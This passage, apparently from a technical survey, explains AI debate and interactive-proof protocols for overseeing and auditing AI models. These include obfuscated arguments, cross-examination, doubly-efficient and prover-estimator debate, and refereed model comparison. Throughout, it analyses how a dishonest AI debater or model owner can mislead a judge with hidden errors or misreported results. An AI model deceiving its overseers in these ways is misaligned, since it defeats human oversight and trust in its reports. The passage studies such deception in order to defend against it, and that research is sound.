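The theorem allows this because it gives both debaters unlimited computing power. It also assumes that they play perfectly and that the judge settles the last small dispute correctly. Any fact that a debater reveals must be genuine, because a judge who never sees a coin can't tell which debater is right about how it landed. Irving and colleagues called the theorem an analogy and did not expect practical systems to solve all of PSPACE. Real debates would work only if lying is harder than refuting a lie,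 which they considered an empirical question. Their experiment used a judge that saw a few pixels of an image.

### Tests with people

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tried debate with people in every role. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about short physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with very capable judges who spent about an hour. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or drew attention away from the weak parts of their argument.

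The team then divided debates into rounds. Each side made a few short claims, the other side objected, and the next round dealt with only one of the objections. The judge decided the whole debate on its last round. Dishonest debaters now exploited vague wording. For instance, a debater could mention "density" early on and decide later whether this meant the density of the ice alone or of the ice with its air bubble.

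To prevent this, Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know how the argument continued, so it cannot choose whichever meaning is now convenient. If several copies give different answers, the debater can show the judge the contradiction. In debates between humans, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate can answer in place of a copy. With computationally unlimited debaters, cross-examination extends what the judge can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, the same class that a judge reaches when one prover forgets its earlier answers.

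### Obfuscated arguments

Even with these rules, a dishonest debater could win with a long argument containing an error that neither side could find. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). As far as they could tell, a debater could make such an argument for every physics question they studied.

The liar picks a related statement that is about 50% likely to be true if the liar's answer is wrong. The liar claims that this statement is true and that it implies the answer. If the answer is wrong, at least one of the two claims is false, but nobody knows which. The liar then defends both claims in the same way.

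Barnes and Christiano give a version in formal logic. Let F be the false conclusion and A a statement that neither debater can settle. The liar claims "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the claim "if A, then F" is false. If A is false, the claim "A" is false. To defend any claim P, the liar picks a new unsettled statement B and makes two further claims:

- if B, then P;
- if "if B, then P" is true, then P.

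When P is true, both of these claims are true. When P is false, exactly one is false, and B determines which. Each round of splitting therefore doubles the number of claims and leaves exactly one false. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 claims, each equally likely to be the false one. The honest debater could identify it only by settling ten statements that neither side can settle. A judge who checks one claim at random has less than one chance in a thousand of finding the false one.

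The midpoint game has the same weakness, because the honest player needs to know which half is false. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that this number is not prime without finding its factors. A liar who says that it is prime can split the possible factors into two ranges and claim that neither contains one. An honest debater who could always choose a range that contains a factor would find one after about a thousand choices, but factoring the number is much harder than showing that it has factors.

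Against an obfuscated argument, an honest debater can say only that there must be an error somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. In both cases, the judge sees one debater trust the argument and the other doubt it, and almost every step anyone checks is correct. A judge who accepts any argument the opponent cannot fault will therefore accept obfuscated ones, while a more suspicious judge will also reject correct ones.

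With RSA-2048, the honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring is unusually hard, so failing to find an error in the liar's argument means little. Barnes and Christiano found no comparable way to recognise the false physics arguments, since correct ones were also long and depended on every step holding. Two correct arguments, each less than half written out, already contained about 30 claims apiece. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to favour the honest side on it, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

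They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can trust only conclusions that this debater could verify in full. For polynomial-time debaters, the class of claims the judge can verify shrinks from PSPACE or NEXP to MA, which is like NP except that the judge may toss coins. A judge can verify claims in MA by reading one written proof, so having an opponent no longer lets the judge verify more claims.

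### Human judgement as a black box

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) looked for a form of debate that an honest debater with limited computing power can always win. They wanted it to cover questions such as whether a contract contains an unfair clause. The theorems about proofs in earlier sections require an exactly defined claim, but whether a clause is unfair depends on what people think of it. A developer can collect people's answers but has no formula for how they reach them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore model human judgement as a black box that answers any yes-or-no question in a single step.

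A theorem relativises if it stays true when every party may consult the same arbitrary black box. Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, doesn't relativise, and the earlier bound for "every entry is 0" shows why. Suppose the claim is that people would answer no to every question of 20 bits. Their answers form a ledger of 1,048,576 entries, all 0 if the claim is true. A computer can check this claim with very little memory by asking the questions one at a time. But a judge with one prover must ask at least 349,526 of them, whatever the prover says. For questions of k bits, the bound is one third of 2^k, which soon exceeds what a polynomial-time judge can ask. With some black boxes, PSPACE therefore contains claims that no single prover can prove to such a judge.

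Shamir's proof turns a computation into polynomials by replacing "x and y" with xy, and "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), so that the judge can test a claim at values other than 0 and 1. This is impossible for a step that consists of asking a person, because someone who can say whether a contract is fair cannot say what the answer would be if the third bit of the contract were 17. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the PCP theorem also fails with a black box. Its proofs break a computation into small conditions that a judge can check separately, and nobody knows how to break a person's verdict on a whole contract into such conditions.

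With two opposed debaters, the judge doesn't need to look inside the black box. Bob can refute a false claim about the 20-bit questions by naming one exception. In the midpoint game, if the last disputed step is a question to people, the judge asks them. The theorem that debate can decide all of PSPACE therefore relativises.

### Writing out the whole argument

A debate is doubly efficient if the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs much less. Suppose Alice claims that a computation of T steps ends in yes, and that some of its steps are questions to people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this protocol:

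1. Alice writes a transcript with the result of every step, including a prediction of each human answer.
2. Bob points to one step as wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the entries it depends on, and checks it by asking people at most one question.

If Alice's transcript is correct, every step passes. If the right answer is no, the transcript must contain at least one step that doesn't follow from the entries it uses, because a computation without such a step ends in the right answer. Bob can find that step by rerunning the computation. An honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and the judge needs time proportional to log T times the length of one question.

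For the parity claim, Alice writes down the running tally after each of the 1,048,576 ledger entries, and Bob points to one place where it goes wrong. The judge reads two tallies and one ledger entry. The midpoint game took twenty rounds to find this place. Here Alice and Bob each speak once, but Alice has to write more than a million bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a form of cross-examination, because the judge can question any part of the transcript without reading the rest. With AI debaters, a developer can also run a fresh copy of the model without the earlier messages and ask it for the same entry. If the judge has to read the whole debate, the midpoint game still needs only a constant number of human answers, but the judge has to read about log T snapshots of the computation's memory.

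Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to collect studies, exclude those with clear flaws, keep only randomised trials that lasted at least six weeks, and combine the results. People must judge whether a study has a clear flaw. One debater, Alice, carries out the plan and predicts their answers. If her opponent, Bob, disputes the exclusion of one study, people need to judge only that study. Alice can also write the plan and justify each part before carrying it out. The number of human answers stays constant, provided that people with enough time could have checked the whole argument.

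During training, people answer only the judge's questions, because the debaters rely on their own predictions of people's answers. Once the system is in use, people answer no questions, and users accept Alice's answer unless Bob objects. The theorem allows a debater to misreport its predictions, but it requires the honest debater's predictions to be accurate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may overestimate what AI systems can do. They leave open whether a similar protocol would work with approximate predictions, or with people who answer some questions wrongly.

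### Twenty million answers

People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider a black box that answers yes with a probability that can differ between questions. Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long computation. The protocol therefore requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probability of a yes changes by at most δ for every question, the probability that the whole computation ends in yes changes by less than K times δ.

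Suppose everyone answers no to each of 1,000 questions. One computation picks a question at random and repeats the answer, while another checks whether the number of yeses is odd. If the probability of a yes rises from zero to 0.1% for every question, the random pick gives a yes with probability 0.1%, but the number of yeses is odd with probability 43%. K is therefore about 1 for the random pick and at least several hundred for the parity check. For a computation of T steps, K grows at most in proportion to T.

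In this version, Alice gives the probability of a yes at each step. The debaters draw a random number between 0 and 1, and the step counts as a yes if the number is no larger than Alice's probability. To stop either debater from rigging the draw, each contributes a number, and they use the fractional part of the sum. The result is uniformly random as long as one of them is honest.

Bob can object to any of Alice's probabilities. The judge then asks people that question r times, and rejects Alice's claim if the share of yeses differs from Alice's figure by 1/(4d) or more. The constants are

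d = ⌈150K⌉ and r = 192 · d² · log 100,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithm is natural, because the proof relies on a bound on sampling error that uses powers of e. With K equal to 1, d is 150 and

r = 192 · 22,500 · 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

Settling one objection thus takes about 20 million human answers. This number is a constant in the theorem because it is the same for a computation of a thousand steps and one of a trillion. It is large because the judge has to detect a difference of 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. It also grows with the square of K, so when K is 10 the judge needs about two billion answers.

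Running the whole computation with real people would take at most T answers, so with these constants and K equal to 1, the debate can save human effort only if the computation contains more than about 20 million questions. The constants can be improved, since Hoeffding's inequality gives the same confidence in the judge's estimate with a sixth as many answers, or about 3.3 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalised the theorem in Lean with somewhat different constants.

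The protocol guarantees only that the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time. Repeating it about 130 times and taking the majority verdict would raise this to 99%, but each repetition could require another 20 million answers.

### Arguments too long to write out

In doubly-efficient debate, Alice cannot hide an error by leaving claims unexplained, because people must be able to judge every step. But the resulting transcript may be far too long to write. Brown-Cohen and Irving, in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), consider an AI system that has learned shortcuts people cannot follow. If its own reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and each takes 1,000 smaller steps to explain to people, the full transcript has a million steps.

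A recursive debate seems to need only 2,000 steps. Alice writes the 1,000 steps of the system's own reasoning, Bob objects to one, and Alice explains only that step in detail. But Alice can fill those 1,000 steps with claims that neither debater can settle, including one that is false. Bob doesn't know which step to dispute and would have to work through all one million smaller steps to find the false one.

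Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest that Bob could test whether Alice really knows the answers. In the factoring example, Bob can multiply two secret primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a given range. Because Bob knows the answer, he can expose a copy that guesses wrong. The test requires questions that look just like the real ones but whose answers Bob knows. For some problems, such as some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, creating a question with a known answer is as hard as solving one. Brown-Cohen and Irving had no general solution at the time.

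### Estimating where the error might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) replaces the opponent who must find the error with one who only estimates probabilities. Alice, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. In the last round, the judge compares Bob's probability with a human answer.

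In each round, Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she correctly identifies its direction, and loses points if she doesn't. In the earlier rounds, the protocol measures the error by comparing Bob's probability for a claim with the probability implied by those he gave its subclaims. Alice also gains points at the start if her answer to the main question matches a random yes or no drawn according to Bob's first estimate.

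Suppose Alice gives an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that one of the ten is false and that each is equally likely to be false. This agrees with his view that the whole argument is false, and gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points otherwise, so her average gain is zero. In most debates the chosen subclaim is true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If Alice splits that subclaim the same way, the error shrinks to 1 percentage point.

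A dishonest Bob can use the same estimates against a correct argument. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. Bob again says that one is false, and Alice can show an error of only 10 percentage points in his estimate for any subclaim. The protocol therefore works well for an honest prover only if the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

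If a conclusion needs all ten of its true subclaims, ρ is 10. If it needs only a majority of them, ρ is 2, because at least five must be wrong to destroy the majority. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. With 300 studies, a liar has to overturn 50 of the 200 favourable ones, or a quarter, to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. Computer scientists call this measure fractional block sensitivity.

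If the argument is stable and Alice can answer every subclaim, she can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points by being honest, where d is the number of levels of subclaims. This holds against any estimator, however powerful. The points at stake grow by a factor of ρ each round, so that catching Bob late in the debate makes up for any earlier losses. The other half of the theorem is about a prover who may lie. For every strategy that Alice might use, there is an estimator that keeps her average payoff to at most

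(share of questions that Alice answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η (eta) is a small allowance for Bob's limited computing power. This half doesn't require stability. When an argument is unstable, an honest prover may fail to establish a true claim, but a liar still cannot profit on average.

Stability also affects how quickly a system can learn from debates. With ten subclaims at each of five levels, an opponent who follows subclaims at random finds a single hidden flaw in one debate out of 100,000. With ρ = 2, prover–estimator debate gives a useful training signal after on the order of 2^5 = 32 debates.

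These guarantees are averages over many questions, so the judge can still get a particular question wrong. In the earlier protocol with fixed human answers, the honest debater could win on every question. Here, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice answers most questions correctly if training reaches an approximate equilibrium in which she commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as possible. To guarantee 95% accuracy with ρ = 2 and five levels, Alice must be able to give a stable argument and answer all its subclaims, and each of these conditions may fail on only about one question in 6,400.

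Bob's computing needs grow with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each round can have only a few subclaims. The proof constructs a good estimator by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers. Nobody could do this in practice, because the debate is supposed to find those answers. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but whether ordinary training can find one is an empirical question.

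Developers could make some arguments more stable by collecting many pieces of evidence for each claim and taking a vote. The pieces must be independent, and the protocol doesn't check this. If they share an error, the vote can make a false claim look well supported. *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists reliable human answers as a further assumption a developer would have to defend. Mathematical proofs are a poor fit for voting, since one wrong step can invalidate the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could instead write such proofs in Lean for a computer to check, and keep debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

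## Comparing and auditing AI models with few evaluations, 2025 to 2026

Measuring how often an AI model is right can take a lot of effort, because checking each answer may require an expert's opinion or a laboratory experiment. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) give the example of two models that predict how proteins interact. To check one prediction, a researcher may have to synthesise the proteins, purify them and image them with an electron microscope. Canetti and colleagues ask how few such checks a judge needs to pick the better model with the help of two provers, at least one of whom is honest.

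A model's loss is the probability that it gets a random input wrong. With high probability, and whatever a dishonest prover does, the judge must pick a model that satisfies

loss of the chosen model ≤ α · (loss of the better model) + η.

With α = 1 and η = 5%, the judge may pick a model whose error rate is up to five percentage points higher than the better model's. With α = 1.1 and η = 0, the chosen model may make at most 10% more errors than the better one, even if the better one errs only once in a million inputs.

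### Settling one disagreement

A judge working alone can draw random inputs, run the experiment for each, and pick the model with fewer errors. If the models' error rates differ by at least five percentage points, 3,685 experiments keep the risk of picking the worse one below 1%, by Hoeffding's inequality.

With two provers, the judge needs to run at most one experiment. The judge sends the 3,685 inputs to both provers, who run the experiments and report the results. If the provers agree on every result, the judge can use them all, because one of the provers is honest. If they disagree, the judge runs the experiment for the first disputed input to see which prover was wrong, then uses only the other prover's results.

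For comparison, Canetti and colleagues adapt a one-prover protocol from 2021. The judge runs about 1/η experiments in advance and hides the inputs to those experiments among about 1/η² others. The prover doesn't know which results the judge already has, so a prover that falsifies enough results to change the verdict is likely to be caught.

The provers can also save work, because only inputs on which the models disagree affect the comparison. Where the models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong. If the judge also tolerates a ratio of 1 + ε between the losses, the provers need to run experiments only for about 1 + 1/ε² of the disagreements. Leaving out constant factors, the numbers of experiments are:

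| Help | Experiments by the judge | Experiments by each prover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/η² | – |
| One prover | 1/η | 1/η² |
| Two provers, one honest | 1 | 1/η² |
| Two provers, with a ratio of 1 + ε also allowed | 1 | 1 + 1/ε² |

### Sampling from the rare disagreements

These methods fail when η is zero, because the disagreements may be too rare to appear in a random sample. Suppose each input is a 40-bit string, and all of the roughly 1.1 trillion possible inputs are equally likely. Two yes-or-no models disagree on 1,048,576 of them, or about one in a million. More than 99% of the time, a random sample of 3,685 inputs would contain no disagreements.

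The judge could ask the provers for some disagreements, but a liar would choose ones that favour the worse model. Canetti and colleagues therefore make the provers certify that each disagreement is a random one:

1. A prover states how many disagreements there are in the whole list of inputs and in each half. The opponent points to a half with a false number, and they continue with that half. After 40 rounds one input is left, and the judge runs both models on it. The provers then swap roles, and the judge keeps a total that has survived this test.
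2. The judge picks a random number i between 1 and the total.
3. A prover names the i-th disagreement in the list, and the judge runs both models on it to confirm that they disagree.
4. The judge uses the counting game from step 1 to confirm that exactly i − 1 disagreements come earlier in the list.

An honest opponent can expose a total that is wrong by just one. With only one prover, the splitting protocol follows a random half, so it reliably catches only large errors.

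On each disagreement, exactly one of the two yes-or-no models is right. Suppose the better model is wrong on a of the disagreements and the worse model on b, and both are wrong on c other inputs. If the worse model makes more than 1 + ε times as many errors, then

b + c > (1 + ε)(a + c), so b > (1 + ε)a.

The better model is therefore wrong on less than 1/(2 + ε) of the disagreements. For ε = 10%, this bound is 47.6%, and a majority vote over 4,062 random disagreements picks the worse model less than 1% of the time.

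The provers can run the 4,062 experiments, and the judge then settles their first dispute as before. The provers can also run the two models, so the whole procedure takes at most one query of any kind. The communication is about 1 + 1/ε² times a polynomial in the input length. Canetti and colleagues note that a judge with a single prover would have to look up the right answer for almost every input to do as well.

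Numerical predictions are harder to compare because one huge error can outweigh many small ones. The judge samples each input in proportion to its probability multiplied by the distance between the two predictions, because when the predictions are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. The judge then calculates each model's share of their combined error on each sampled input, averages these shares across the sample, and picks the model with the lower average.

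The better model's average share is at most its loss divided by the average distance between the predictions. That average distance is at least the difference between the two losses. If the worse model's loss is more than 3 + ε times the better model's, the difference is more than 2 + ε times the better model's loss, so the better model's share is below 1/(2 + ε). The guarantee is weaker than for yes-or-no answers, because the chosen model's loss may be up to 3 + ε times the better model's.

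### What the single query depends on

The judge must be able to choose which input to test. Suppose one of two models is always right, the other differs from it on a single input that comes up with probability η, and the judge receives only random inputs with their right answers. A liar can behave exactly as an honest prover would if the other model were always right. The two provers then make the same claims whichever model is right, so the judge learns nothing until that input turns up, which takes on the order of 1/η samples. Canetti and colleagues prove the same bound for a judge who can test any input but cannot look up its probability.

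The provers may also have to do a huge amount of computation. In the 40-bit example, they have to run both models on all 1.1 trillion inputs to count the disagreements. No general method avoids this if the provers can only run the models. Suppose each model outputs "yes" on one secret input and "no" on all others, and one of the models is always right. The provers can't tell the models apart until they find one of the secret inputs, which takes on the order of 2^d runs for d-bit inputs.

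The problem stays hard even when the parties have the models' code. For any 3-SAT formula, one model can compute "the formula holds and the first variable is true" and the other "the formula holds and the first variable is false", with a coin toss deciding which model is the truth. If some setting satisfies the formula, the models differ, and the judge must identify the right one with probability at least 2/3. If no setting does, both models always output false, and the judge's choice matches the coin only half the time. Running the protocol repeatedly therefore reveals whether the formula is satisfiable, so the parties' work must be at least about as hard as 3-SAT. Canetti and colleagues conclude that the work is exponential if 3-SAT takes exponential time, but the algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 rule out that premise. The bound for provers who can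 only run the models still holds.

The work is manageable for some models. If each model depends on only ten bits of the input, and the provers know which ones, they need to try at most 2^20 combinations, however long the input is.

The protocol also needs an honest opponent. If both provers give the same false result, the judge sees no dispute and accepts it. Even if the provers are rivals, the judge disregards one of them after the first dispute, so the other can then lie unchallenged. Canetti and colleagues suggest adding one more query at the end, in which the judge asks the discredited prover to point out one of the other prover's false results and checks it. They expect provers with opposite goals to behave well enough in practice, and note that an older protocol of this kind, for delegated computation, is used commercially with payments that reward honesty.

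Finally, the method for settling disputes assumes that every question has one fixed answer. If two honest provers used human graders who disagreed on 1% of cases, the provers would differ on about 37 of the 3,685 inputs. The judge would then discredit an honest prover after the first difference.

### Auditing a model with only its owner's help

A company that wants to sell a model may have no rival willing to check its claims. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris study a judge who has help only from the model's owner. The owner might claim that 90% of the model's answers are correct. Since the owner has only estimated this rate, the judge should tolerate a small error. Suppose the judge must accept if the true rate is within one percentage point of the claim, and reject if it is more than six points away. The difference between these limits,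 here 0.05, is the tolerance gap g.

An evaluation is running the model on one input and grading the output. The judge collects random inputs and sends them to the owner, who evaluates them all and reports how many answers were correct. If the reported share is close enough to 90%, the judge checks the count with the splitting protocol. With the theorem's constants and at most a 2% chance of a wrong verdict, the owner evaluates 16,955 inputs and the judge evaluates 367 of them.

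Working alone, the judge could reach a verdict with the same confidence by collecting and evaluating 3,685 inputs. The owner's help cuts the judge's evaluations by a factor of ten, but the judge has to collect more than four times as many inputs. If grading an answer takes ten minutes, the judge's grading takes 61 hours instead of 614. The help is worthwhile only if inputs are easy to collect. The reduction in evaluations grows as the gap shrinks. At g = 0.01, the judge evaluates 1,840 inputs instead of 92,104.

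As with counts in a ledger, the judge makes about 1/g evaluations and the owner about 1/g². Couteau and colleagues prove that these counts are optimal up to a constant factor. The bound for the judge comes from the replay argument. A liar's facts need to differ from facts that satisfy the claim in only about a 1.5g fraction of the entries, so a judge who makes far fewer than 1/g evaluations will probably miss every change.

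The bound for the owner has a different proof. One person could play both the judge and the honest owner, which would give a test without a prover. Such a test needs on the order of 1/g² evaluations, so the judge and the honest owner together must make at least that many, even when the owner takes over most of the judge's evaluations.

An owner who evaluates only a sample must also accept some risk that an honest audit will reject a true claim. Suppose the owner claims that half of a ledger's entries are 1, but all of them are 0. If the judge and the owner together look at fewer than half the entries, the rest could still contain all the 1s the claim requires. A judge who never rejects a true claim would therefore have to accept this false one.

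### Samples that no conversation can replace

The judge in this protocol collects on the order of 1/g² fresh inputs, and conversation with the owner cannot reduce that number by more than a constant factor. Suppose two populations contain the same kinds of input in slightly different proportions, so that the model's success rate is acceptable in the first and too low in the second. The owner can say about the second population exactly what an honest owner would say about the first, so the judge can distinguish them only by the inputs collected. The explicit lower bound is weak, 19 inputs for the 90% claim with g = 0.05, but it quadruples each time g halves.

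The bound doesn't apply to claims close to 0% or 100%. If the owner claims that the model never gives a harmful answer, the judge can evaluate the model on 90 random inputs, without the owner's help, and reject the claim if any answer is harmful. A model that gives harmful answers more than 5% of the time passes this test with probability below 1%.

Claims about a whole distribution, such as the claim that all N possible inputs are equally likely, can require far more samples. Herman and Rothblum (2025), in *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property*, give a four-message protocol in which the judge draws about √N/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Some properties take nearly N samples to test without a prover, so for a trillion possible inputs and constant ε, the protocol can reduce the number of samples from roughly a trillion to a million. They also prove that no protocol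 can work with substantially fewer samples, however much the parties communicate. The protocol is sound only against liars with polynomial computing time, and it assumes hash functions for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output.

Herman and Rothblum (2025), in *Proving Natural Distribution Properties is Harder than Testing Them*, study whether an analyst who has tested a distribution with relatively few samples can also prove the result with few. Couteau and colleagues report that this is not possible for many natural properties, including whether a distribution is uniform and certain measures of how concentrated it is. If the honest prover's number of samples must also grow more slowly than N, no protocol for these properties gives the judge a real advantage over testing alone.

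Couteau and colleagues avoid this obstacle in two ways. First, they count evaluations separately from samples, so a protocol that saves only evaluations can still be useful. Second, they consider inputs from a public generator, a program that turns a string of random bits into an input. If the judge can choose those bits, the population becomes a ledger with one entry for each possible string. The judge can then describe a large sample to the owner with a short seed and generate only the inputs that need checking, which takes only about 1/g inputs and 1/g evaluations.

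Many auditors can share the owner's work. Once the owner has fixed the model, a public lottery draw can determine the random bits, so nobody can tailor the model to the audit. The theorem requires 31,692 generated inputs to cover 100 criteria at g = 0.05, less than twice the number for one criterion. Any number of auditors can then check a claim with a few hundred evaluations each.

The resulting certificate applies only to generated inputs, and the protocol doesn't measure how far their distribution is from that of real inputs. If the two distributions differ by at most 1% in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event), the success rate over the whole population is off by at most one point. For a group that makes up 5% of the generated inputs, the bound allows an error of up to 50 points.

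### When the judge and the owner grade differently

The judge and the owner may also disagree about which answers are correct. If they grade 1% of answers differently, for example, a judge who rejects the owner's count after one mismatch would often reject an honest owner. Couteau and colleagues instead let the judge run the splitting protocol many times and count the mismatches.

The judge accepts if the mismatch rate is at most 2.5%. An honest owner produces mismatches in about 1% of the runs. If the owner's claim is more than six points off by the owner's own grading, it is more than five points off by the judge's grading. The owner's reported count must be within about one point of the claim, or the judge will reject it immediately. The count is therefore at least about four points away from the judge's grading, which produces mismatches in at least about 4% of the runs.

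In general, if the average disagreement is at most κ, the judge has to distinguish a mismatch rate of about κ from one of about g − κ. These rates differ by the reduced gap, g − 2κ, which is 0.03 in this example. For scores from 0 to 1, the judge records a mismatch with probability equal to the difference between the two scores.

The owner now makes about 1/(g − 2κ)² evaluations, and the judge about g/(g − 2κ)². With the theorem's constants and a 2% risk of error, the judge evaluates 8,530 answers, compared with 10,234 for a judge working alone with the same graders. The owner's help therefore reduces the judge's work only a little at this gap, but it helps more when both the gap and the disagreement are small. Couteau and colleagues also have a version for graders who differ slightly on almost every answer, in which the judge ignores differences up to a set size. In one of their examples,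 this version needs about twenty times fewer evaluations by the judge, leaving out constant factors.

The protocol certifies the success rate according to the owner's graders. It assumes, without checking, a known limit on how often they disagree with the judge's graders. No protocol can work if the two sides may disagree too often. Suppose they may grade up to 3% of answers differently, and the judge evaluates every possible input and finds that 86.5% of the answers are correct. By the owner's grading, the rate could still be 89.5%, in which case the judge must accept the claim of 90%, or 83.5%, in which case the judge must reject it.

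## How many bits the judge of a debate must read, February 2026

With two rival provers, a judge can compare two AI models by running a single experiment, but counting only experiments leaves out what the judge reads from the provers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count both in *Debate is efficient with your time*. Their measure, debate query complexity, is the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the facts and the debate together, to reach the right verdict every time.

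The claim is a function f that gives 0 or 1 for every string x of n facts. Both provers know f and see all of x. Prover 0 argues that f(x) = 0, and Prover 1 argues that f(x) = 1. They take turns writing one bit each for k rounds. Prover 0 writes α₁ to α_k, and Prover 1 writes β₁ to β_k. The judge then reads at most ℓ bits of x, α and β, choosing each position in the light of the bits already read, and announces a verdict M(x, α, β). This judge tosses no coins. The debate works if the honest prover can always force the right verdict:

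- if f(x) = 1, then ∀α₁ ∃β₁ … ∀α_k ∃β_k: M(x, α, β) = 1;
- if f(x) = 0, then ∃α₁ ∀β₁ … ∃α_k ∀β_k: M(x, α, β) = 0.

The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". So when f(x) = 1, Prover 1 can reply in turn to each of the other prover's bits, whatever they are, and lead the judge to the verdict 1. The debate query complexity of f is the smallest ℓ for which such a debate exists. The definition does not limit k or the provers' computing power.

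By this measure, checking the claim that every ledger entry is 0 takes 21 queries instead of one. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which entry the opposing prover has named, then one more bit to read the entry itself.

### How far a judge can reach

A judge with one query can look at only one position. With two queries, the judge can reach three positions across all possible runs, because the second position may depend on the first answer. In general, a judge with ℓ queries can reach at most 2^ℓ − 1 positions across all runs.

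These positions must include every fact that matters to the claim. If the judge doesn't read entry 500,000 in any debate, changing that entry changes no verdict. The prover who could force a win before the change can still force one after it, so the claim cannot depend on entry 500,000. For a claim that depends on all n facts, 2^ℓ − 1 must therefore be at least n, so ℓ must be greater than log n (all logarithms in this section are to base 2). On the ledger of 1,048,576 entries, 20 queries reach only 1,048,575 positions, so the judge needs at least 21 queries.

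Therefore, no debate about "every entry is 0" can use fewer reads than the one above. The same is true of the ledger that records who wins each of the 1,048,576 possible games of twenty moves. The provers play the game, and the judge reads their twenty moves and the one entry for that game.

### Walking down a circuit

For other claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues build debates out of circuits. A Boolean circuit evaluates a claim using gates that each turn two bits into one. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from a fact to the output.

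Suppose the circuit has only AND and OR gates, and the provers disagree about its output. At an OR gate, the prover who says the output is 1 must name an input that is 1. At an AND gate, the prover who says the output is 0 must name an input that is 0. They then disagree about the gate or fact that feeds that input, and they repeat this until they reach a fact, which the judge reads to decide who won. The prover who is right about the circuit's output can stay right at every step. The judge reads one bit for each gate on the path, plus the fact, so the debate query complexity is at most the depth plus 1.

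The idea comes from a game by Karchmer and Wigderson. One player holds a string for which f is 0, the other holds a string for which f is 1, and they must find a position where the strings differ. The number of bits they must exchange equals the depth of the shallowest AND/OR circuit for f.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues state the depth bound for gates of any kind, but their proof covers only AND and OR. The walk in their proof stops at an XOR gate, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1, because neither input alone determines the output. The provers can get past the gate in two moves, in which one says which input is 1 and the other disputes one of the two values. For the parity of the ledger, this procedure is the same as the midpoint game. The tree of XOR gates is 20 levels deep, so the provers make 40 moves and the judge reads 41 bits.

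### Checking a single gate

A small circuit can still be very deep. If a circuit has n² gates and a depth of n, the judge would have to read more bits during the walk than the ledger contains. Cross-examination works better for such circuits. One prover writes out the value of every gate, the other picks one gate it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that gate.

In one example, the eight facts are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. Five of them are 1s, so a circuit of seven XOR gates that computes their parity outputs 1. Alice, who plays Prover 0, falsely claims that the output is 0.

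| Gate | Inputs | Correct value | Value Alice writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | facts 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | facts 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | facts 5 and 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | facts 7 and 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | gates 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | gates 3 and 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 (output) | gates 5 and 6 | 1 | 0 |

Alice has told one lie, at gate 3. Her values for gates 6 and 7 are also wrong, but they follow correctly from the values she wrote before them, so Bob would lose if he pointed to either. He points to gate 3 by writing 011, which is 3 in binary. The judge reads these three bits, then Alice's value for gate 3, then facts 5 and 6. The facts are 0 and 1, so the gate should output 1. Alice wrote 0, so she loses after six reads.

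As in doubly-efficient debate, Alice had to lie at some step, though she could have chosen a different one. If she writes 1 for the output gate, she has conceded, and Bob can win by pointing to that gate.

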